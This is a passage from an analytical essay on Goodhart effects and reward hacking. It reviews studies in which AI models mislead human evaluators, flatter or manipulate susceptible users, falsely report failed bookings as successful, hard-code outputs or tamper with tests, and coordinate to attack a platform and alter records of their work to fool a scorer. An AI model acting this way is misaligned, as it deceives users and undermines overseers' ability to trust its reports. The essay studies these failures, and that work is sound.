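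Both reward models were 79.8% accurate on held-out comparisons, yet they led to nearly opposite failures. Held-out accuracy measures an evaluator on answers people have already sampled, so it is a poor guide to what a policy will learn from that evaluator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports a similar result for evaluators that reason before scoring. They do better on validation data, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy trains against them.

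### Penalties and limits on selection

The most common remedy is to subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which penalizes moving away from the starting policy. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty worked only as a form of early stopping. It made training settle closer to the starting policy, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. With heavy-tailed error, as described earlier, the penalty can fail altogether.

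Wang and colleagues attribute their plateau to the penalty. With a much weaker penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties. But this was a single exploratory run, and the main runs showed falls of up to 0.10, so the evidence for their explanation is weak.

For best-of-n, the corresponding remedy is to limit n. Suppose an answer's quality equals its position u in the score ranking, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. The expected quality of the best of n is then

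n/(n + 1) · 0.95ⁿ⁺¹

This is 0.45 for a single answer, peaks at 0.62 for n = 4, and falls to 0.07 for n = 50. Strong selection can be much worse than no selection, even when the evaluator is right about 95% of answers.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a method for finding the best n for best-of-n selection, using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. They also study softer selection, which picks an answer with probability proportional to exp(λ · proxy score). Setting λ to zero gives a random choice, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In their experiments with trained reward models, a well-chosen λ kept the true score at its peak.

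They state a theorem that, for any bounded true score, the expected true score has at most one turning point as n grows. This would make the search easy, but the claim is too strong. Suppose the top 0.01% of answers in the last example are perfect. Expected quality then peaks at n = 4, falls to about 0.01 at around n = 120, and climbs above 0.9 by n = 25,000. The theorem does hold if quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and then falls, which is probably the usual case.

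Other remedies change the evaluator. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models. This works best when their errors differ, but models that share their pretraining tend to make the same errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, and proposes using the policy's internal states to adapt the reward model during training.

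Wang and colleagues audited randomly chosen answers, replacing each one's proxy score with the gold score, minus a fine if the proxy score was far too high. With the expected fine held constant, auditing 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points. The higher audit rate also required ten times as many gold scores, so part of the improvement may come from training on the true goal more often.

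### The extremal effect in the stage claim

The best-known curves of a proxy failing under optimization mostly show extremal Goodhart effects, according to the researchers who first reported them, but the stage claim omits these effects. The gold-model experiments support the first half of the claim's second premise, that optimizing policies put pressure on the evaluator's errors. They do not support the second half, that this pressure brings in adversarial effects, because the true score can fall a long way even when the policy is too weak to manipulate anything.

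Adding the extremal effect to the list for optimizing policies would not quite fix this, because best-of-n produces the same rise and fall with a policy that never learns. The difference is that reinforcement learning moves the outputs further. In the Qwen experiments of Wang and colleagues, formatting came to account for 35% of one policy's unmatched gain, while selecting the best of 256 answers showed no such pattern.

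That distance, relative to the range of the evaluator's data, seems to matter most. Ordinary predictive loops are partly protected because each refit adds data from the region the last round reached. The extremal effect is therefore associated with strong optimization, through training or selection, against a fixed evaluator. A predictive loop can meet that condition if it selects strongly enough between refits, and developers can keep an optimizing policy from meeting it as long as they stop optimization early and retrain the evaluator.

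## When exploitation counts as adversarial

In the gold-model experiments, the true score fell even though the researchers thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model. One could still call that fall adversarial, since training selected for the reward model's errors. So the second premise of the stage claim, that optimizing policies introduce adversarial effects, is almost trivially true in this sense of "adversarial" and hard to establish in others.

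### Three meanings

People use the word in at least three ways:

- *Rival goal*: an agent has a goal, W, that differs from the designer's goal, V. The agent knows that the designer selects for a high proxy, U, so it makes high values of U coincide with high values of W. This is roughly how Garrabrant originally defined the effect.
- *Manipulation*: "the policy actively manipulates the proxy", in the words of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The policy must be able to act on the evaluator, but it need not have any aim beyond a high score.
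- *Search*: any process that finds the evaluator's errors counts, whatever drives it.

The premise is easiest to defend in the search sense, which requires only errors and enough pressure to find them. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) comes close to this usage. It interprets Manheim and Garrabrant's list as separating harmless drift from "optimization that seeks the gap", and it treats the gap between score and true quality as a property of the evaluator, regardless of the optimizer's intent.

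But the search sense of "adversarial" makes the premise too easy to satisfy. Best-of-n selection would count as adversarial, and so would a ranker that picks the best of a million machine-written answers, so the label would no longer separate optimizing policies from predictive loops. It would also overlap almost completely with the extremal effect, which can occur without an opponent.

Calling exploitation adversarial in the manipulation sense requires evidence that the policy acts on the evaluator, for instance by misleading the person who gives the score. The rival-goal sense requires evidence of a goal that the policy would pursue even where it conflicts with the designer's. Garrabrant's own AI example sets a demanding standard, since the system does what people want while it is too weak to do otherwise and later uses its power for something else. A falling true score is weak evidence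 of either manipulation or a rival goal, because it also occurs without them.

### Who applies the pressure

Since an adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's account has to work through one of the other three effects, the adversarial label says who applies the pressure, while the other three labels say how the proxy fails. On the answer site, the two questions combine like this:

| How the proxy fails | The site applies the pressure | A software seller applies the pressure |
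|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The site ranks a lucky answer first | The seller posts fifty similar answers and keeps the one that got lucky |
| Extremal | The site picks a 10,000-word answer | The seller writes 10,000 words because the ranker favours length |
| Causal | The site pins an answer, and its votes rise | The seller buys votes |

Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point with a teacher who changes students' grades. The gradebook looks the same either way, but the effect is causal if the teacher is also the person using the grades to measure learning, and adversarial if someone else uses them and the teacher has different aims.

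Their two main models of adversarial effects differ in where the agent's motive comes from. They relate the first to Campbell's law, the principle that using a social indicator for decisions encourages people to corrupt it. In this model, the agent already has its own goal, W. The designer's proxy is still U = V + X, and the agent selects for W · X, the product of its goal and the designer's error. The agent selects first, knowing that the designer will later select on U.

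Suppose a software seller writes many drafts for the answer site. Half are useful, half sound confident (the rest hedge), and half recommend the seller's product (the rest recommend a competitor's). These three features are independent. Readers give an answer one vote for being useful and one for sounding confident.

1. The seller posts only confident drafts that recommend its own product and hedged drafts that recommend the competitor's. If we write +1 for "confident" and "own product" and −1 for their opposites, these are the drafts with W · X = 1.
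2. Half of the posted drafts still recommend the competitor, so the seller has gained nothing yet.
3. The site shows only answers that got both votes. All of these sound confident, and every confident draft that the seller posted recommends its own product.

| Drafts the seller posts | Answers the site shows | Share recommending the seller's product |
|---|---|---|
| All | Those with both votes | 50% |
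| Only those with W · X = 1 | All | 50% |
| Only those with W · X = 1 | Those with at least one vote | 67% |
| Only those with W · X = 1 | Those with both votes | 100% |

The seller gains only when both the seller and the site select, and the harder the site selects, the more the seller gains.

If W and the error X are independent, the covariance between W and W · X is the mean of X times Var(W). The agent's proxy is therefore uncorrelated with its goal only if the mean error is zero, although Manheim and Garrabrant let the error have any mean. Selecting on U raises the mean error among the selected cases, which makes the covariance positive.

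Readers lose nothing in this example, since every answer with both votes is useful. They would lose if the seller's product were the worse recommendation. They would also lose if errors varied in size, because the seller would then prefer drafts with large errors, which would make the votes noisier.

In the cobra model, the designer rewards the agent for increasing the proxy, so the agent adds the proxy to its existing goal. The agent then looks for a cause of the proxy that was previously constant or unnoticed.

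Suppose the proxy is the number of dead cobras a villager hands in, and the goal is to remove wild ones. Before the bounty nobody breeds cobras, so the number handed in equals the number of wild cobras removed. The villager has 56 hours a month. The first wild cobra takes 2 hours to catch, the second 4, the third 6 and so on, so hunting all month yields 7. Breeding a cobra takes 5 hours. Once there is a bounty, the villager can hand in the most cobras by catching 2 and breeding 10. The number handed in rises from 7 to 12, while the number of wild cobras removed falls from 7 to 2. In the last table's terms, this is a causal failure with another agent applying the pressure.

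Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent only selects harder on the proxy it is rewarded for, and so produces regressional or extremal effects. Training a policy on a reward closely resembles this, except that the policy had almost no goal before training. The fall in the gold-model experiments is adversarial if we regard the policy as an agent the designer has given an incentive, but extremal if we regard it as part of the designer's own search. No measurement of U and V could decide between these descriptions.

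### Sorting by the specification instead

In 2019, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar proposed a mapping that ignores who applies the pressure and asks where the specification goes wrong. A designer starts with wishes, chooses a formalism such as reward functions, writes down one particular reward function, and then builds hardware and code to compute it. Each step can introduce a gap:

- The best reward function available in the formalism may still be slightly wrong. Optimizing it causes regressional effects.
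- The designer may write down a worse one, which works in ordinary situations but has its maximum somewhere unwanted. This causes extremal effects. It includes specification gaming, as when an agent in a boat race circles forever, hitting the same reward targets, and never finishes.
- The system may interfere with how the reward is computed. This is tampering, a causal effect. In one test environment, an agent that should deliver diamonds can instead change its reward function so that rocks count too.

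Krakovna and Kumar were unsure where adversarial effects belong, but concluded that these effects can occur at any of the steps, since an adversary can exploit any difference between the proxy and the goal. Among learned systems, they applied the term only to those that have a goal of their own and behave well in training for strategic reasons.

This mapping would relabel most of the second premise's examples. Finding outputs that a reward model overrates is specification gaming, and so would be extremal. Human feedback is also something a system can tamper with under this mapping, so a chatbot that misleads its users to get better ratings would be a causal case, although it is clearly adversarial in the manipulation sense.

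Another worry is that the category may be too broad. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* describes its author's earlier doubt that such a broad category was useful, and a less confident objection that its definition refers to agents while those of regressional and extremal effects are statistical. Mixing the two kinds of definition makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything, but the post accepts this mixture as probably unavoidable. It concludes that "adversarial" is a good category, but still finds it extremely broad compared with the others and tries to subdivide it. For example, it separates rewards with an unwanted maximum from rewards that point the wrong way before the maximum. An agent that kept collecting penalties learned to walk out of bounds, because that ended the episode. The post also suggests a type in which deceiving the person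 in charge is easier than doing the job.

Manheim replied that failures involving several agents are all single-agent failure modes, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Manheim thereby concedes the overlap. The reply also suggests that we can use the labels without losing information if we describe how the proxy failed and, separately, what evidence there is of an opponent. The stage claim instead places "adversarial" after "regressional" and "causal", as if a single failure could not be both causal and adversarial.

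### Finding, targeting and modelling

Experiments on trained models seldom reveal goals directly. They can show how closely a policy's behaviour depends on the evaluator, and this dependence varies by degree.

A policy has *found* an error if it produces outputs that the evaluator overrates. If readers reward confident answers and the policy starts answering everyone confidently, past reward fully explains the change.

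A policy *targets* an error if it exploits the error only where some cue indicates that this will work, for example by sounding confident only to readers who never check. The evidence for targeting is that the output changes when only the cue changes. Past reward can also explain this change, because confidence was rewarded with some readers and not with others.

A policy *models* the evaluator if its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the evaluator. For example, it might stop sounding confident after reading that specialists will now score its outputs, even though no specialist has scored them before. It might also look for information about how it is scored, or act on a false belief about it. These behaviours are harder to explain by past reward for the same outputs.

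None of these requires a rival goal. A student who asks what will be on the exam is modelling the examiner, but may want only what the school wants.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) give a good example of finding without modelling in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated institutions, 32 of them from real regulations that were later amended to close loopholes. They removed the amendments and trained a language model to propose strategies that scored well under the old rules. They did not tell the model to look for loopholes, but its instructions listed the ones it had already found and could no longer use. Its strategies matched 61% of the real amendments, and 91% of its strategies matched at least one amendment.

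Sampling from the untrained model with the same budget matched 54% of the amendments, so much of the result needs only search. The model may also have read about some of these loopholes, since the researchers took them from news reports, forums and policy documents. The trained model could not reliably tell which of two plans the simulator would score higher. This finding is the most useful here because it suggests that training found gaps in the rules without teaching the model to predict its evaluator.

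### Misleading human evaluators

A reward model's errors matter more if people share them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with about 150 hours of human evaluation. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

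For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and one on judgements of this kind of argument. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests. 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output was produced before or after training.

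| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. On the questions, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote while failing most of the official ones.

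The researchers also trained models on true correctness. These models improved and, when wrong, misled people far less often, so flaws in the proxy reward seem to have caused the effect. But the models trained on proxy rewards never received scores from the people they misled. They found outputs that the proxies overrated, and the human evaluators overrated them too. The models also had no information about individual evaluators, so they could not target any particular one. This is strong evidence of an effect on people, but it shows only that the models found such outputs.

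Later work casts doubt on how typical the training was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model saw only a short piece of each passage during training. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that piece contained too little information to determine the answer. The reward models did not see the passage at all, so they could not check answers against it. Under these conditions, training can teach a model little except how to sound right. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

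Chandna and colleagues then reran the question-answering task with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of stagnating, which is good evidence that the original result does not carry over to better-designed training. The evidence about the cause is weaker. In a control run, they kept their other changes but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the proxy score rose. The missing text alone therefore cannot explain the original fall, although they blame it entirely on that in their summary.

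They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They report that the original paper's first author defended the reward model's limited view as following earlier work with human judges. The measurements of misled evaluators therefore still hold for those particular models, but they no longer give much support to the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models.

### Singling out susceptible users

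A policy trained on user feedback can condition its behavior on the user, because a conversation reveals a lot about the person who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct converse with users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and used the new version in the next round.

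The model already had safety training and began with mostly harmless replies. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users' harmful plans and agreeing with extreme political views when this brought good ratings. In one setting, users could not see that the model's attempt to book a ticket had failed, and the model learned to tell them it had succeeded.

In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for a therapy chatbot, so the researchers varied the share of users who did so. Even when it was only 2%, the model learned to behave harmfully with those users and appropriately with the rest. It gave different advice in two conversations that differed only in the user's described character. The result did not depend on describing the susceptible users as gullible.

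A made-up example shows why rarity gives so little protection. Suppose susceptible users approve of 90% of harmful replies and 50% of honest ones, while everyone else approves of 10% and 70%. With 2% of users susceptible:

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 69.6% |
| Harmful with everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful only with susceptible users | 70.4% |

Harming every user scores very poorly, but harming only the susceptible ones scores better than honesty whenever any users are susceptible. If fewer users are susceptible, the model learns the pattern more slowly because the training data contain fewer examples, but the same policy still scores best. A smaller share of susceptible users also makes the harm harder to see in averages. In the experiment, when 2% of users were susceptible, standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

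When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant also adapted: it stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making one. Selection explains this change as well as an opponent changing tactics would, because the filter removed one kind of rewarded reply and left another.

These results meet the standard for targeting. They also support the second premise in the manipulation sense, if manipulation means behaviour that misleads the person giving the score. Gao and colleagues had considered policies of up to 6 billion parameters too weak for adversarial strategies, but here an 8-billion-parameter model used one. This model was newer and better, but it also faced many different scorers, some easy to exploit, whereas the earlier policies faced one frozen reward model, so what a policy can learn about its scorers may matter as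 much as its general ability.

The evidence for intent is much weaker. Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, which it had not done during training. The reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate users, but almost always justified this as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the situation. The researchers suspect that training had biased the model's reasoning towards justifying the rewarded behaviour, and they draw no firm conclusion about its real motives.

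The experiment also had no real users. Williams and colleagues cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as making their own results more credible, but the later problems with that study weaken this support. But Chandna and colleagues, one of whom also led the user-feedback work, say that optimizing for user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people. They consider user feedback importantly different from paid annotators' feedback. Williams and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will score it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share on average.

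### Agents that tried to learn how they were scored

The strongest evidence of modelling comes from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined what the agents did and why. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

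OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. They worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway, and the attack grew out of this. METR concluded that the main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

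The agents had read a paper about the evaluation and wrongly inferred that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer, as well as whether it was right. OpenAI had not implemented a check on their method. The agents already had a way to produce answers that would have passed, but they did not rely on it and put great effort into getting around the check they expected.

This is hard to explain as a policy that merely drifted towards outputs with high scores, because the actual scorer would have rewarded the simpler cheat. The agents' actions make sense only given their beliefs about the scorer, which they got at least partly by reading. Those actions also fit their written reasoning, so the conclusion doesn't rest on the reasoning alone, as it would in the scratchpad experiment.

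The incident also meets the standard for manipulation, at least as an attempt. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in altering the records of their own work. In every case METR saw, their stated reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, not people.

It is less clear whether the agents had a rival goal. OpenAI wanted to measure their abilities and the agents were trying to pass, but passing may only have been the goal that the evaluation set them. That goal does not easily explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others. METR describes a general inclination to help their peers, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Neither account is evidence of a lasting goal opposed to the designers' goals.

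The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and used AI agents that they describe as often unreliable to do much of the reading. The agents ran on one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the agents had given a misleading account. The basic facts about the scorer are probably still correct, since OpenAI knew what it had implemented, but the analysis of motives is less certain.

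The larger gap in the evidence for the stage claim is that this happened in an evaluation. The agents were already trained, and METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. Training may have rewarded fooling similar scorers, in which case the agents were partly repeating a habit, or they may have worked out the strategy during the evaluation from a general drive to pass.

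## Whether the effects arrive in order

The Hugging Face incident does not fit easily with the idea that exploitation is a later stage, because the agents had already finished training and it is unclear what earlier stage, if any, their exploitation followed. How much the incident counts against that idea depends on what "stage" means.

### Three readings of "stage"

If the stages are periods of *time*, a single system goes through the effects in order. The answer site's logs would show lucky answers at the top in the first weeks, then answers getting votes because they are ranked high, and only later answers written to fool voters. A system in which the adversarial effect came first would be a counterexample.

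If stages are levels of *capability*, the order should appear when systems are compared. A weak model trained on votes would show only the earlier effects, while a strong one might show all of them from the start. Demski and Garrabrant's remark about optimization power fits this reading. So does the "escalating hierarchy" in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, where policies first exploit surface features such as length, then fake the reasoning behind an answer, then exploit the evaluator's biases, and finally tamper with the tests or tools that people use to check them. A stronger model exploiting its evaluator less than a weaker one on the same task would count against this reading.

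If stages are *layers*, each new effect adds to those already present. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the effects often occur together. For example, a software seller who games the site still benefits from lucky votes, and the top position still attracts more votes. This reading implies nothing about dates or ability, but it would be wrong if an effect disappeared when the next one began.

The claim that the effects come in stages is ambiguous. Describing drift and exploitation as successive conditions suggests that one follows the other in time, but saying that optimizing policies "add" adversarial effects suggests that these are layered on top of the existing effects.

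### When exploitation starts during training

The best evidence for an order in time comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), which followed a model through reinforcement learning against a flawed evaluator. The share of solutions that passed this evaluator rose to 86%. The share that passed a stricter one peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%. Three behaviours crossed a fixed threshold in the order the researchers had predicted:

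- judging whether its own solution was correct, at about step 27;
- recognising what the flawed evaluator rewarded, at about step 47;
- reasoning about how to exploit the difference, at about step 103.

All three came before exploitation was frequent, but they are stages on the way to one kind of exploitation and don't correspond to the four Goodhart effects. The model also recognised its evaluator about 50 steps before the true score peaked. So some modelling of the evaluator, which stricter definitions of the adversarial effect require, came before the kind of fall in true score that earlier experiments attributed to the extremal effect.

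The timing is very different for different exploits. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks and compared the proxy reward with true performance as training went on:

| Exploit | Before training | After training | When proxy and true performance separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: giving up correct answers when users disagree | 34.1% | 67.6% | Late, after a long period of agreement |
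| Length: average answer in tokens | 142 | 341 | True performance peaked early, then declined |
| Code gaming: hard-coding outputs or manipulating tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | Earliest, and abruptly |

If exploitation moved from surface features to tampering over time, code gaming should have come last. But these were separate runs on separate tasks, so they show that timing depends on the task, not that any one system went through the stages in reverse. The timing probably differed because a hard-coded output earns the full reward as soon as the model finds it, whereas agreeing with users often coincides with real helpfulness for a while.

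It is hard to tell how far true performance fell in the coding task. Beigi and colleagues say it collapsed to below its starting level, but in their final results the share of problems solved on held-out tests rose from 31.6% to 37.1%.

Models were also trained specifically to find exploits while evading a detector. Training only on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training only on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. So neither exploit seems to be a precondition for the other.

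Even the date of a single exploit is not very stable. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in an evaluator and dated the onset of exploitation to the first step at which both the excess proxy reward and the use of the shortcut passed set thresholds. Because exploitation grew gradually, the researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and reported a range of dates, which differed substantially between biases. *SimHack* (2026) defines onset as the first step at which half of the sampled outputs exploit the reward. For the same starting model, onset came at very different times when the researchers changed the training curriculum, the number of samples or the learning rate.

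A result like "step 103" therefore reflects the training recipe as much as a stage of development. Sometimes there is no onset, because an exploit can be present from the beginning, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

### Capability and sudden drops

The main experimental support for the capability reading comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments: traffic control, COVID policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained agents whose parameter counts varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment.

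In one traffic task, the true goal included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small agents merged their car onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which can earn a higher proxy reward. Suppose nine cars drive at 80 km/h but slow to 70 to let a tenth car merge, which then also drives at 70. The average speed is 70. If the tenth car stays on the ramp, the average is 72, even though its driver never completes the commute.

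For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents got larger. Four of those cases had a *phase transition*, a size at which the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply. The gold-model experiments, by contrast, produced smooth average curves. Proxy and true reward had a strong positive correlation in most of the cases the researchers checked, so weak correlation doesn't explain the drops.

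The phase transitions are sudden only when models of different sizes are compared. Each agent is a separate training run, so the transitions don't show a single system changing abruptly over time. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt varied training time in the Atari game, where longer training first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. But they count training time as a form of optimization power, and within a single run it is hard to tell whether time or capability explains the change.

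Their results also support only part of the capability reading. Greater ability made some failures possible, but the results don't show a sequence of effects. An agent that parks on the ramp has found a gap in the reward, and it doesn't need a model of its evaluator or a rival goal to do so. In the COVID task, the larger agent kept both hospital use and average restrictions low by acting early. The researchers count this as worse because their true reward also included the political cost of early restrictions, so the size of the failure depends partly on what they left out of the proxy.

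### Exploitation without retraining

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had a language model revise college application essays without changing its parameters. For five rounds, one copy of the model graded an essay and gave advice, and another rewrote it. Human readers then graded every version using the same criteria. With GPT-3.5, the model's grades rose well above the human grades, which fell in the last round. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave grades close to the human ones. The history shared by the grader and the rewriter seems to have caused the gap, which was not statistically significant when they saw different amounts of that history.

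The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and human grades rose again in the later rounds. This conflicts with a simple ordering by capability, but GPT-4 also did the grading, so the comparison changed both the writer and the evaluator.

In 2024, Alexander Pan and others studied feedback loops of this kind at deployment. According to a summary by Pan, He and colleagues, a language model that repeatedly revised tweets for engagement also made them more toxic. An early study in *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, looked at agents that repeatedly revised code after running it. On one benchmark, 73.8% of the agents' optimizations raised the proxy without improving the real task, and on another, 46.8% did.

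A model's surroundings can also turn exploitation on. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. A correct program would always fail that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to report a task they could not complete. Some agents could also read a file of earlier submissions by teammates, with a label that said whether an automatic check had accepted each one. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, gave these results in several separate experiments:

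| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The model's parameters and the rule against cheating stayed the same throughout, but the information about what others had done and what the check accepted changed. This is a feedback loop without training, because one agent's accepted output becomes part of what the next agent reads. In networks of 256 agents with a single planted cheater and no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

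The cheating was also partly reversible. Among agents that went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. These results would be hard to explain if exploitation were a stage that a system enters and stays in.

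Differences between models don't follow an obvious order of ability either. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

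These experiments used only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Some agents may also have taken an accepted cheat as a sign that the rule no longer applied. They often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. If so, their behaviour was closer to misreading what the designer wanted than to exploitation, but just as hard to place in a fixed sequence of stages.

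### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulsive plans. The release finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and the company began to restore the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Such a change can have a sudden effect even if the model has not become more capable. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer earns the higher total reward if ratings make up 30%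 of it (0.74 to 0.69), but the flattering one does if they make up 50% (0.75 to 0.70).

Each of the four effects could describe part of what happened:

| Effect | What it would mean here | What would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The new model's lead in user tests was partly luck | Whether the lead shrank with a new group of users |
| Extremal | Ratings tracked quality at ordinary levels of agreement, but not at the level the update produced | Ratings and independent judgements of quality for versions trained with different weights on user ratings |
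| Causal | Flattery raised ratings without improving the answers | An experiment that adds flattery to otherwise identical answers |
| Adversarial | The model misled users to get good ratings, or flattered those most likely to reward it | Whether its answers changed when only the signs of a user's susceptibility changed |

The causal description has the most support, since OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. The extremal description is also plausible, because ratings were often a useful signal and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The trouble may have started only when the changes together pushed the model beyond its usual range. Luck probably explains little, because a new group of users would presumably enjoy flattery too.

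The evidence for an adversarial effect is thin, because the model could have learned to flatter all users without modelling any of them. OpenAI says that the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, which might indicate targeting, but it found no evidence that memory broadly increased the problem.

OpenAI selected twice, first in training and then in deciding whether to release the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, largely because users in an A/B test liked it. Such tests also measure thumbs-up ratings, so the test shared an error with the reward it was meant to check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

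It is unclear in this case whether the effects arrived in order, because users got the whole change in a single release and the published accounts don't include measurements taken during training that could show which came first.

### Effects out of order

People can game a purely predictive model as soon as they know how it works. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). A phone app predicted traits such as income from how people used their phones, and offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to those it classified as, for example, high earners. When participants learned the decision rule, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. The performance of a model that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to fake fell by only about 8%.

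Björkegren and colleagues invited people to game the app, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary life. But they also cite a case from Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility rule for a public programme. The resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

These are adversarial effects in the rival-goal sense, and they occur without any optimizing policy. They begin when people know the rule and have something to gain, and neither condition depends on how the model learns. Perdomo and colleagues treat such gaming as a special case of performative prediction, so the theory of predictive loops includes it. The first premise of the stage claim can still be true, since it is only about proportions, but this gaming rules out a strict order in time.

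A predictive loop can also leave its original range without strong selection, if the data respond so strongly to the model that retraining never settles. Suppose a website forecasts the price of a typical house. When it forecasts $200,000, houses sell for $200,000, but each $1,000 added to the forecast raises the sale price by $1,100. The site sets each new forecast to the latest sale price. If the first forecast is $210,000, the forecast reaches about $226,000 after ten rounds and $374,000 after thirty.

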